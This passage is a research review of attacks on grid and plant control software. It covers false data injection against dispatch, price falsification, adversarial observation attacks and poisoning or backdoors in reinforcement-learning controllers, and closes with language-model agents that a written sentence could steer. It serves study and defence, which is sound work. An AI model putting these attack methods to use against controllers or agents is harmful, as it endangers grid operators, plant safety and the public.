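In *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), Chu, Pinceti and colleagues simulate a control room to see what happens when the operator's software is more realistic. One part of the simulation models the physical grid and produces the readings. The rest carries out state estimation, contingency analysis and dispatch, partly with code from commercial grid software. They falsify the readings on their way to the control room, let its software compute a new schedule, and then apply that schedule to the true demands.

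The platform holds three grids: a small artificial one on the map of Washington state with 179 buses, a model of the Polish system with 2,383 buses, and an artificial one on the map of Texas with 2,000 buses. The attack results presented all come from the Texas grid. They are taken from an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the experiments in full.

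The 2020 experiments began with an attacker who assumed that the operator used simple dispatch. At the hour of peak demand, the busiest piece of equipment was a transformer carrying about 77% of its rated power. The attacker's model predicted an overload for every size of false change tested, but the true flow on the transformer did not change. The model showed the transformer at its limit before the attack, whereas in the simulated control room, contingency limits elsewhere on the grid had already restricted the schedule, and the transformer's own limit was not binding. The false demands did not affect any binding constraint, so the schedule stayed the same. Attacks on the five busiest lines and transformers gave similar results.

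The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the operator's software, including the emergency rating of every line, how fast each generator can change its output, the reserve policy, and how the software accounts for lost power. They regard this as barely realistic and meant it as an upper bound on the danger. Before the attack, contingency analysis listed 25 cases in which the loss of one line would leave another above 90% of its emergency limit. The attacker targeted each case in turn, falsifying reported demands by up to 10% or 20%.

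Eight of the 25 attacks could cause an overload, but only if a particular line also failed. Most of these overloads were less than 10% above the limit. In the case Chu and colleagues describe in most detail, the operator's screen showed a grid that could survive the loss of any single line. In the simulated physical grid, five lines would have exceeded their limits after an outage, with the worst at 112.2% of its limit. No attack caused an immediate overload. The researchers tried to cause one on the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers, but failed even when they let the reported demands differ from the true ones by 90%.

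A small change to the two-place example shows why. Suppose two identical lines join A and B, each able to carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so contingency analysis limits the pair to 100 MW in total, or 50 MW each. The attack still pushes the true total to 120 MW. Each line now carries 60 MW, well within its limit, but the attack has used capacity reserved for a failure. If one line fails, the other is overloaded with all 120 MW.

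Whether that counts as serious harm is a matter of judgement, and the same four researchers have interpreted it differently in two papers. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented overloads after an outage on the same artificial grid as evidence that clever attacks can succeed. The 2020 paper presents the need for an outage as evidence that they mostly fail. The later interpretation seems better supported. Line failures are uncommon, and as the 2020 paper notes, an attacker who could cause one deliberately could probably black out the grid without falsifying any data. A line that is 5% over its limit also takes time to heat up and disconnect, and the operator may restore the failed line before then. But the operator has still lost a protection that the screen shows as intact, and so would have no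 reason to restore it.

The attacks also needed extensive access. To keep each demand within 10% of its true value, an attack on one target had to falsify the apparent voltages at 250 buses, which required control of the measurements across an area of more than 800 buses. Larger changes could reduce the number of buses involved, but would be easier to notice.

The evidence has gaps that could make a grid look safer than it is. Before the attack, no line on the artificial Texas grid carried more than 90% of its normal limit, and a grid with more heavily loaded lines might do worse. The method for finding the worst attack probably missed it in some cases. When the researchers relaxed the limits on the attacker, the predicted flow sometimes fell, which could not happen if the method had found the true maximum each time. The contingency analysis also skips any line whose loss would cut the grid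 in two, so a line like the single one between A and B gets no margin from its own contingency.

Chu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that contingency margins prevent most attacks from causing an immediate overload. Engineers introduced these margins to cope with equipment failures, and the protection against false data is a by-product. An attacker with enough knowledge can still use them up, so the researchers went on to build detectors.

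### Attacks that make a line look too full

Papers that assume simpler operations report much larger effects. Verma and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 118 buses and 4,242 MW of demand. They call the operator's software security-constrained dispatch, but the version they write out includes only ordinary line limits and doesn't limit flows after an outage.

Their attacker can also falsify solar output. Earlier work had ruled out false generator readings because an operator can telephone a large power station to check. Verma and colleagues argue that this assumption no longer holds, because small solar plants often have no direct link to the control room. They let reported demand and solar output each differ from the true value by up to half.

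In the worst of 16 combinations of season and time of day, the cost of running the grid, including a charge for unserved demand, rose from about \$135,000 to \$159,500 an hour, and the software cut off 126 MW of demand, about 3% of the total. At night, with no solar output to falsify, the cost reached \$144,100 an hour and the software cut off 76 MW. False solar readings alone led to only 34 MW of cuts, so most of the damage came from changing demand and solar data together.

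This doesn't contradict the Texas results, because the two attacks falsify line flows in opposite directions. The attacker in Texas makes a line look emptier than it is, whereas Verma and colleagues make selected lines look at least 30% over their limits. The software responds to these false overloads by running expensive generators and disconnecting customers, as in the bottom row of the two-place table. Contingency margins keep true flows low, but they offer no obvious protection against this attack and might make it easier, because they also lower the limits that a false flow has to cross. Nobody seems to have tested this in a control room as detailed as the one Chu and colleagues built.

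The size of the effect depends on generous assumptions. Reported demands that are wrong by half far exceed the 10% to 20% error that the Texas experiments mostly allowed, and an operator whose lines suddenly appeared 30% overloaded would probably ask why before cutting off customers. Limiting the false solar changes to a quarter instead of a half reduced the cuts only to 101 MW, but the limit on false demand stayed at half.

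### False prices

A false price had no effect in the machine hall, but it can mislead anyone who is free to choose how much power to use or when.

Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, studied a market in which the price of electricity changes every half hour and households respond to it. Each household is a small optimiser that weighs the value of using more power against its price. The operator has to announce the price before knowing how much power people will use, and corrects it afterwards:

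$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1} - \frac{2\eta}{\dot{s}-\dot{w}}\, e_{k-1}.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the price in period $k$, and $e_{k-1}$ is the amount by which scheduled generation exceeded demand in the previous period. Supply and demand change with price at rates $\dot{s}$ and $\dot{w}$, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If there was too much generation, the price falls and people use more. With $\eta = 0.5$ the correction is about the right size, and with a larger $\eta$ it overshoots.

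If an attacker makes every household's meter show half the true price, each change in the true price moves demand about 1.7 times as much as the operator expects, given the elasticity Tan and colleagues chose. This happens because people in their standard demand model respond more strongly to price changes when prices are low. The operator's corrections become too strong, and if $\eta$ was already high, each one can produce a larger error than the one it was meant to remove. Under their formula, stability is guaranteed at $\eta = 0.5$ as long as the false price is above about 42% of the true one, and at $\eta = 0.8$ as long as it is above about 76%. An operator can therefore make the market more resistant by correcting more gently, but the market then adjusts more slowly to real changes in demand. False prices that are too high never destabilise this model, because they weaken the response.

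Old prices can do the same damage as low ones. An attacker who sets a meter's clock back makes it apply a price from hours ago, so the household reacts to outdated conditions. Tan and colleagues prove that, in their model, this attack cannot destabilise the market unless it affects more than half of the consumers. However, many meters may set their clocks from the same time server, so an attacker might not need to tamper with each one separately.

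The researchers tested the theory on a simulated neighbourhood network of 1,405 houses. When every house received prices that were four and a half hours old, demand swung so widely that it exceeded equipment ratings by up to 350%, enough to trip circuit breakers and cause local blackouts. In another run, 65% of the houses received prices that were 12 hours old. Demand appeared to settle, but it began to swing again on the twelfth day as ordinary use changed, so a short test would have missed the problem. The results rely on simplified, mostly linear models and on households that all react automatically, so the exact thresholds would not carry over to a real market.

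A false price seems much less dangerous to a single factory. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) models factories that shift production to the hours when electricity should be cheapest. A neural network forecasts the next day's prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and predictions of demand, wind and sunshine. The attacker makes small changes to these inputs. One version of the attack tries to invert the forecast so that the factory buys power when it is expensive. If the average price is €80 and the forecast for one hour is €60, the attacker aims to raise that forecast to €140.

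When the false changes were small and hard for a person to notice, flexible production kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. This makes sense for a factory with a fixed amount to produce, because its schedule depends on which hours are cheapest. Adding €20 to every hour's price would leave the schedule the same, but a much smaller error that swapped the price ranking of two hours could change it.

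The factory loses only money because its safety limits do not depend on the price. The software has to find a schedule that the equipment can follow, whatever the forecast. Each household in the study by Tan and colleagues could also stay within its own limits, but together the households overloaded their shared network because its capacity was not a constraint in any household's decisions.

### Machine-learned dispatch

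Dispatch problems take time to solve, particularly with the full alternating-current equations, and operators need to solve them more often because wind and solar output varies. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the solver. The network learns from thousands of solved cases and then produces a schedule almost instantly.

*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power System Optimizers* (2025) warns that small changes to the inputs can lead a neural network to a schedule that is far from the cheapest or breaks the grid's limits. It also warns that, because the neural network learns from a conventional solver's answers, someone who corrupts those answers can corrupt every schedule it later produces.

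A solution found by a conventional solver satisfies every limit for the data the solver received, which is why the screen in the two-place example shows exactly 100 MW. A neural network only approximates that solution, so its schedule may break a limit even when checked against the false data. This makes it less reliable than the solver, but it also means that an operator who checks the schedule against the reported demands might notice something wrong.

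Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis in Optimal Power Flow*, asked which inputs to a network of this kind most need protection. The usual method is to find the inputs that most influence the schedule. They argued that this can give the wrong answer, because an influential input may also be closely tied to others, which makes a false value easier to notice. They trained a second network to reproduce normal patterns of demand and used it to estimate how noticeable a change to each input would be. They then ranked the inputs by influence divided by this estimate.

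Chowdhury and colleagues checked their ranking by altering inputs one at a time and recording how far the schedule moved and whether several different detectors flagged the change. They report that the ranking identified the vulnerable inputs more accurately than influence alone on test grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses. However, altering a single demand also changes the total, whereas a load redistribution attack keeps the total constant by altering at least two. The changes they measured in the generators' settings also do not show whether any line would have overloaded.

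Nobody appears to have run a learned dispatcher through the full control-room test that Chu and colleagues used. The result would probably depend on the training data, since a dispatcher can only learn to keep contingency margins if the schedules it imitates have them. Chowdhury and colleagues trained theirs on solutions to a standard problem with limits on generators, voltages and the network, and they mention no limits that apply after an outage.

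## What happens when the optimiser is a trained policy?

A neural network that imitates a dispatch solver copies the solver's answers. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies answers. The agent tries actions and learns from the reward that follows each one. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes rewards in the distant future count for less.

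The policy is usually a neural network, and engineers often freeze it after training. Some networks output the action itself. Others estimate how much future reward each available action would bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

A dispatch solver checks every schedule against a list of limits, but a policy network normally has no such list. If the designers wanted a battery never to fall below 10% charge, they subtracted reward whenever that happened in training, and the network learned to avoid it. After training, the limit exists only in the network's weights. This makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because false data only have to change the network's output, whereas false data fed to a solver have to make the harmful action appear to satisfy every limit.

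### Small changes to many inputs

Suppose a policy sets a battery's charging rate on a scale from −1, full discharge, to 1, full charge. It has 31 inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it multiplies each by 0.1, adds up the results and subtracts a constant. Shifting one input by 0.05 moves the action by only 0.005. Shifting all 31 by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves it by

$$31 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.155.$$

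If the agent was about to charge at 0.1, it now discharges at 0.055. No input has changed by more than 5% of its range, which would be 2 °C for an outdoor thermometer covering 40 °C.

Random errors of the same size have a much smaller effect because they partly cancel. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical effect on the action is $0.005 \times \sqrt{31}$, or about 0.028. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the direction of every change, and it grows with the number of inputs.

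Many real policy networks, though not linear, respond approximately linearly to small changes in their inputs. Their response to a particular combination of shifts may also be much steeper than in this example. Training shapes a network's output for the situations that occurred in training, which may not have included a day with slightly higher temperatures, lower prices and less sun than the forecasts allow.

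Researchers call such a change to a policy's inputs an *observation perturbation*. One large falsehood misled the agent in the machine hall, but here the decision might change through the combined effect of small ones, none of which would change it alone.

### From any wrong action to the attacker's goal

The simplest attack is *untargeted*, meaning it succeeds if the agent takes any action other than the one it would have chosen without the attack. A *targeted* attack tries to produce a particular action, such as immediate full discharge. In the most ambitious kind, the attacker defines their own reward and chooses false observations so that the agent's actions maximise that reward over time.

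The difference matters because plants have memory. Emptying a battery just before the evening peak takes hours of slightly wrong actions, none of which needs to be the worst one available at the time. If $\nu$ is the attacker's rule for replacing a true observation $s$ with a false one $\hat{s}$, the plant is in effect under the control of a combined policy,

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a\mid s)=\sum_{\hat{s}}\nu(\hat{s}\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat{s}),$$

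which is the probability of action $a$ when the true situation is $s$. The attacker can choose only $\nu$, within some limit on how far $\hat{s}$ may differ from $s$, and wants the combination to earn the attacker's reward. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the victim as part of the environment. The same holds if the attacker alters actions or rewards instead of observations. Progress in reinforcement learning therefore also helps attackers.

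The idea of imposing a new long-term reward on a trained policy goes back to *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018). An earlier attack had tried to teach an agent the attacker's reward during training. Tretschk and colleagues instead left the trained network unchanged and used a second network to make small changes to its inputs.

The test used Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball across the screen. Eight agents had learned to win points. The attacker wanted them to hit the ball into the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not that won the point. Without the attack, the agents did this by accident about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they did it about as often as agents trained from the start to do so. At the strength used in the main experiment, the changes to the picture were visible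 but would not have disturbed a human player.

Tretschk and colleagues list the conditions the attack required. The attacker had full access to the victim's neural network while preparing the attack, could practise in the same game, and could alter everything the agent saw. The victim also had to stay the same, because the attacker would have had to prepare the attack again after an update. Pong made the attack easier, because an agent that can reach any part of the screen already has the skill the attacker needs. An agent controlling a plant might not be able to produce every sequence of actions an attacker might want.

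Later work replaced the attacker's reward with an example of the desired behaviour, which helps the attacker because rewards are hard to write. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) use people's judgements about which behaviour they prefer to train a policy that serves as the example, then steer the victim towards it. On simulated robot tasks, this produced the chosen behaviours better than existing attacks did. However, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, say the method needs the victim's parameters.

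Yamabe and colleagues removed that requirement. Their attacker supplies a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour and chooses false observations that make the victim's behaviour resemble them. In the most restricted version, the attacker sees the policy's inputs but not its parameters or actions. They report that, in simulated robot and grid-world tasks, this version performed competitively with attacks that had full access. The victim must be running while the attacker practises, which might be hard to arrange unnoticed in a plant.

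They also explain why defences designed around reward can miss these attacks. Many defences are meant to guarantee that the agent's reward stays high even under the worst false observations. But an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at one crossing, or pass a particular shop, may barely reduce its reward. The defender can't train against the attacker's goal either, because they don't know what it is.

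### A simulated building battery

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested these ideas on the simulated battery with 31 inputs described earlier. The simulator, CityLearn, combines recorded weather and household data from a Californian study. Every hour for a simulated year, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge the battery of one residential building. The score compares the building's electricity use with what it would be without the agent, so 1 means no saving and anything below 1 is a saving.

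Broda-Milian and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A *discrete* agent chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, while a *continuous* one could choose any rate in between. In the strongest attacks, the attacker could change the readings sent to the agent and had a copy of its neural network. The researchers assumed this much access because they wanted an upper bound on the danger, and they accept that fewer attackers would have it.

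| Attack | Agent | Electricity use | Daily peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Discrete | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Untargeted, smallest changes that work (two methods) | Discrete | 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.96 and 1.01 |
| Worst action at every hour | Discrete | 3.27 | 2.93 |
| Untargeted, each input changed by up to 0.05 | Discrete | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reversal, each input changed by up to 0.05 | Discrete | 0.96 | 1.14 |
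| Untargeted, each input changed by up to 0.05 | Continuous | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Reversal, each input changed by up to 0.05 | Continuous | 1.24 | 1.93 |

The untargeted attacks in the second row changed about 99% of the agent's decisions, but the building still used less electricity than it would have without the agent. Most of the new actions were close to the old ones, such as charging the battery a little faster, and made little difference to the year's total. The share of changed decisions therefore greatly overstates how well the attack worked.

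The researchers trained a second agent on the reverse of the victim's reward to find the worst action at each hour, then altered the victim's inputs to make it imitate that agent. Electricity use more than tripled. But the changes to the inputs were about ten times as large as in the untargeted attacks, and they moved temperature readings by several degrees at every step, so anyone looking at the readings would have seen that something was wrong.

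Their own method, the *reversal* attack, aims only to make the agent discharge when it would have charged, or charge when it would have discharged, whatever the rate. With the same cap on the changes, it reversed 96% of the continuous agent's decisions, compared with 27% for the untargeted attack.

A change of 0.05, the maximum allowed, could be many times the true value of two inputs, solar generation and the building's net consumption, because they were on a different scale from the rest. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed a less conspicuous attack that left solar generation and the clock unchanged, altered net consumption very little, kept every value physically possible and limited the other changes to 0.03. This attack raised the continuous agent's score by 0.085, or nearly 10%. The agent's normal score was close to the discrete agent's 0.88, so the building would still have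 used slightly less electricity than without any controller. The attack removed most of the saving but did not make the battery hazardous.

An attacker who had no copy of the network and imitated it from records had to change inputs by about 0.13 to cancel the discrete agent's saving, and by 0.05 to 0.06 to cancel the continuous agents' savings. Random noise of up to 0.2 had no significant effect on electricity use.

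The discrete agents were consistently harder to exploit. In the quiet attack, the discrete agent's electricity score rose by only 0.025. To check that this came from the fixed levels and not from the training method, the researchers trained a continuous agent with the discrete agent's algorithm, and its score rose by 0.104. The comparison is imperfect because this agent needed 80 times as much training and a different reward before it performed well. Still, choosing from fixed levels reduced performance in normal operation by almost nothing, which is unusual for a protection. It protected electricity use and daily peaks but not the smoothness of demand, as the score for hour-to-hour swings rose by 0.142 for the discrete agent and by 0.123 for one of the continuous agents. A grid operator might care more about those swings than about one building's bill.

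Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, in which the agent practises against an opponent that falsifies its inputs. The two take turns training, with the opponent learning to do as much damage as it can within set bounds and the agent learning to cope. The bounds were wide, allowing the opponent to move the price by about half of its range and the outdoor temperature by 16% of its range. The adversarially trained agent lost less under every attack, but it used more electricity than the ordinary agent both when nobody was attacking and under the untargeted attack. The benefit clearly outweighed the extra electricity use only against the attacker who worked from records. They conclude that the method isn't worthwhile for a house but might be for a hydroelectric plant or a large energy store, where a failure could affect the grid.

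### Running a van's battery too low

Electricity use in a house is not a safety limit, so the battery results are little evidence of whether an attacker can make a policy break one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, studied an agent that works closer to such a limit. It managed an electric delivery van with a small engine that can recharge the battery on the road. The agent loses reward for burning fuel and for letting the battery fall below 10%. The ideal trip ends with exactly 10% left, so the 10% reserve is a binding constraint on any trip long enough to need the engine.

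The agent receives seven numbers, including the distance travelled, the charge left and the van's position, and adjusts an estimate of the remaining distance. Wang and colleagues replayed 52 recorded delivery trips in a simulator. On one trip of about 40 miles that needed no fuel, small false changes to these inputs made the van burn 2.65 litres. On another of about 50 miles, the agent lowered its estimate when it should have raised it to start the engine, and the charge dropped below the reserve.

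The agent had only seven inputs, and an attacker who could only query it did nearly as much damage as one who could read its network. Attacks prepared on a separately trained agent were weaker, but usually still more damaging than random noise. Having few inputs limits the combined effect of small changes to them, but it also makes the agent easier to study from outside.

### Controllers trained to be safe

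One response is to put the limits into the training problem explicitly. *Safe reinforcement learning* keeps two accounts, a reward $J_r$ for doing the task and a cost $J_c$ for breaking safety rules, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the amount of violation the designers will tolerate. This resembles the dispatch problem, but the limit applies to average behaviour in training. Once the policy is running on false observations, there is no guarantee that it still holds.

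Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* how little an attacker would need to know to break a trained controller. Their attacker never queries the controller or sees inside it, but has a simulator of the same task and 20 recordings of the controller, or a similar one, behaving safely. The attacker uses these to estimate which conditions a safe controller avoids, then picks small false observations that should lead the controller towards them.

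The tests covered five simulated driving and flying tasks. The table shows for how many time steps per run, on average, the vehicle broke its safety rule under the largest permitted change to the observations.

| Task | Safety rule | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circuit | Stay inside a side boundary | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car on a straight | Stay in a corridor, below a speed limit | 0.10 | 256.62 |
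| Drone on a circuit | Stay inside a side boundary | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone on a straight | Stay in a corridor, below a speed limit | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Car in road traffic simulator | Stay below 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |

A run of the first four tasks lasts at most 300 steps, so the vehicles on the straight courses broke the rules most of the time. For the drone on a circuit, the total understates the damage from larger changes, because the drone failed so early that it had little time to break the rule.

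The attacks were hard to detect from the rewards. In the traffic simulator, the car's average reward was 256.5 without an attack and 246.7 under the strongest one. The straight-flying drone's reward rose from 829 to 964 as the attack grew stronger, although it stayed below its normal level of 1,137. Breaking a speed limit often helps a vehicle make progress, which can keep its reward high. Similarly, an operator who judged a plant agent by its savings could miss an attack that made it break operating limits.

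Some of this damage is due more to fragile controllers than to a clever attacker. Fan and colleagues tested three sizes of change on each task, and their attack beat random noise in 12 of the 15 cases. In the other three, noise did at least as well. At the medium size, noise alone made the straight-flying drone break its rules in 129 steps per run, about twice as many as the attack did. An ordinary faulty sensor would also cause problems for a controller like that.

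The defences gave mixed results. Adversarial training reduced the circuit car's violations from about 97 steps to between 65 and 72, but the drone on the straight had 108 to 259 steps of violations, compared with 66 when undefended. Penalising the policy during training if a small change in its observations changed its actions worked much better. The best version of this method cut violations to 0.8 steps for the car and none for the drone. However, the method could also reduce the drone's reward by about half when there was no attack.

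Yamabe and colleagues tried to reduce that loss of normal performance. They proved a limit on how much an attacker can gain, whatever behaviour the attacker wants. The limit shrinks as the policy becomes less sensitive to its observations, particularly early in a run, so they penalised sensitivity more at the start than later. This kept robustness about the same as with a uniform penalty and improved normal performance by 28.2%. It isn't obvious what would count as early in a cooling plant that operates for years, since its operation isn't divided into tasks with a clear beginning, as a robot's is.

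Driving cautiously also helped. Fan and colleagues found that some controllers for the straight car course had learned to drive more slowly, with a reward of 721 to 794 instead of 853. These controllers broke no rules under small and medium attacks, and under the largest attack they broke rules on 29 to 68 steps instead of 257. They had kept the kind of margin that an optimiser in a plant tends to remove.

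Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a real robot, a small car that drove around an indoor track using a camera. Under attack, the car left the track in 17 of 19 attempts, compared with none of 20 without interference and none of 5 with random noise. The researchers changed numbers inside the computer after it had processed the camera image, so the experiment does not show that anyone could fool the camera itself.

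### When the agent learns from false data

These attacks all leave the trained policy unchanged, but an attacker with access to the agent during training can alter the policy by corrupting the rewards, stored data or environment it learns from.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the standard description of false rewards. In their model every state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent observes

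$$\hat{R}(s)=C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may differ from state to state. If $C_s$ changes nothing, the agent sees the truth. If an energy meter reads low whenever a certain pump is running, $C_s$ improves the reward in exactly those states. The model makes no distinction between a broken meter and a tampered one. Performance depends on the *regret*, the true reward the agent misses compared with the best possible policy.

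No learning method can solve the problem without some assumption about how the reward is corrupted. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent observes 0.9. The true reward might be 0.9 if the sensor is accurate, or 0.1 if the sensor reports 1 minus the true reward. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, so it acts the same way, and any reward it gains in one case it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The agent in the machine hall faced the same problem.

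Assuming that only a few states are corrupt and that good states are common does not prevent large losses. In some environments with $n$ states open to corruption, an agent can lose $1-1/n$ of reward at every step forever, out of a maximum of 1. This is true even of an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and not as its goal. Such an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state with a high observed reward is actually bad.

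An agent can overcome corrupt reward information about a state by also learning about that state from other sources. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true rewards once it sees each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, because a majority of those must be right. With $q = 1$, it needs three. In a plant, several independent records of the energy used in each operating mode might serve as these sources. But the guarantee fails if more than $q$ sources are corrupt, and someone who can rewrite the database that holds all the records can corrupt them all consistently.

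*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) describes another solvable case. If false rewards differ sharply enough from the rewards of similar states, an algorithm can identify them and the agent can still learn the best policy. The paper demonstrates this in two simple grid worlds. The method suits broken sensors better than attacks, because an attacker can make false rewards change smoothly.

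### Choosing the policy an agent will learn

An attacker who knows the learning method can choose which policy the agent learns, as well as spoil its learning. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, each holding a situation, an action, a reward and what happened next. The attacker changes only the rewards, and by as little as possible. Ma, Sun and colleagues prove that the attacker can always make the agent learn the chosen policy, whatever it is, if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation and action.

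Their smallest example has two states and two actions, staying and moving. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, so the best policy is to stay. The attacker wants the agent always to move, and to estimate moving as worth 1 more than staying. The smallest change to the records that achieves this swaps the two rewards, so that staying appears to earn 0 and moving 1. The agent then correctly computes the best policy for the altered records.

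How large the changes have to be depends mainly on how bad the chosen policy is. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which the attacker's action falls short of the best one in any state, according to the clean data, plus the required margin. With the best choice of changes, the largest change to any single reward lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\Delta.$$

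A longer history of records does not force the attacker to make more conspicuous changes, although it may require more of them. The attacker needs only slight changes to produce a policy that is slightly worse than the best one, which favours an attacker who wants gradual wear over one who wants a spectacular failure.

Ma and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker can read and edit the whole training set. They also found that a learner's structure can restrict the attacker. A standard linear controller can only learn policies that would be best for some cost function of a fixed form, so the attacker has to choose among those. In both cases the agent's model of how the plant responds stays correct, because the attacker hasn't changed the records of what happened next. An engineer who tested the model's temperature predictions would find them as accurate as before.

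Other researchers have extended this work on poisoning to agents that learn while they operate, and *COPA* (2022) summarises the results. Huang and Zhu worked out when false rewards succeed against one common learning method. Sun and colleagues poisoned agents in several complex simulated environments by making changes when they would do the most damage. *COPA* described poisoning stored data without knowing the learning method as an open problem at the time.

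A *backdoor* is harder to notice. The attacker manipulates training so that the agent learns its task normally but switches to the attacker's behaviour when it observes a particular trigger, which in a plant could be an unusual combination of readings. The agent would perform well in acceptance tests that don't include the trigger. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the range the environment could produce, and fail when the training system enforces that range. A plant owner can easily check for such rewards, since an energy meter has a maximum reading.

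An attacker can also change the conditions in which the agent learns, without falsifying any data. If someone keeps a neighbouring unit running abnormally while a cooling agent trains, the agent will learn to run the plant under those abnormal conditions. Checking the sensors would not help, because their readings would all be accurate. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers a version of this attack in which the attacker uses the behaviour of a second agent to influence the first.

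### Why the agent stays wrong

When an observation attack ends, a frozen policy receives true inputs again and returns to its usual decisions. The battery may be empty and the van stranded, but the agent needs no repair. Ma and colleagues distinguish false observations, which change the inputs to the policy $\pi$, from poisoning, which changes $\pi$ itself so that true readings lead to the wrong action.

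More learning does not necessarily correct an error caused by false records. Suppose an agent estimates the reward of an operating mode as the average of its records, and 100 false records make that mode look 10 units better than it is. After 100 true records, the estimate is still 5 units too high, and reducing the error to 1 unit takes 900 true records in total. The agent does at least collect those records, because it keeps choosing the mode.

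If the false records make a good mode look bad, the agent avoids it and collects no new evidence, so the error can last indefinitely. Occasional experiments help, but an agent that experiments only with promising actions, as Google's cooling agent did, might never retry a mode with a bad record. Retraining from the same stored data reproduces the error. Engineers can remove it only if they know which records are false, or if they have a copy of the data from before the attack and know when the attack began.

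### What a simulator leaves out

Apart from the robot car, all the experiments on trained policies described here took place in simulators or games, which probably makes the attacks look easier in some ways. Tretschk et al. and Fan et al. let the attacker practise in the victim's environment or a close match to it. Nobody has a perfect copy of a working refinery, and Fan et al. leave attacks prepared on an inaccurate copy to future work. Real plants also have local controllers that accept only certain setpoints, operators who notice noises and smells, and interlocks, none of which appear in the battery or robot simulations.

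Simulators can also fail to show harm. CityLearn models buildings' demand but not the grid that supplies them, so Broda-Milian and colleagues could measure a peak in demand but not whether it would cause a blackout. Its scores record electricity use, not battery damage. A policy might wear out a real compressor by reversing its load every few minutes, but a simulator that doesn't model wear would show only a slightly higher energy bill.

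Most of these experiments attack a network that maps observations directly to an action or to a score for each action. Google's cooling agent, the best-documented agent in use, instead compares the predictions of ten networks before it acts. False inputs that would cause errors in one network might make the ten predictions diverge, which would make the agent more cautious. But the ten networks were trained on the same records, so they might all be wrong together. None of the experiments here tested an agent of this design.

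## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A trained policy receives a fixed set of numerical inputs at every step, and nothing else can affect its action. A language-model agent can also read messages, manuals and maintenance notes. This ability is the main reason to use one in a plant, since operators write down much of what they know. But it also lets an attacker change the agent's action by writing a sentence, without tampering with a sensor.

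### Language models in process control

Published tests mostly use laboratory rigs and simulators. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language models control two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The model received the temperatures and proposed a power level for each heater, aiming to bring the average temperature to a target. Other agents checked each proposal and sent it back if it would move the temperature the wrong way or exceed the power limit.

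On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 missed the target by an average of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller. Vyas and Mercangöz call this similar performance, but in a simulated copy of the heaters the model's error was about three times the PID controller's. Each decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and sometimes more than a minute. The heaters kept warming during that time, so the readings in the prompt were out of date before the model finished.

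The models also made mistakes in physics. One model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another case, a model's temperature prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, during which the true temperature rose by only about half a degree.

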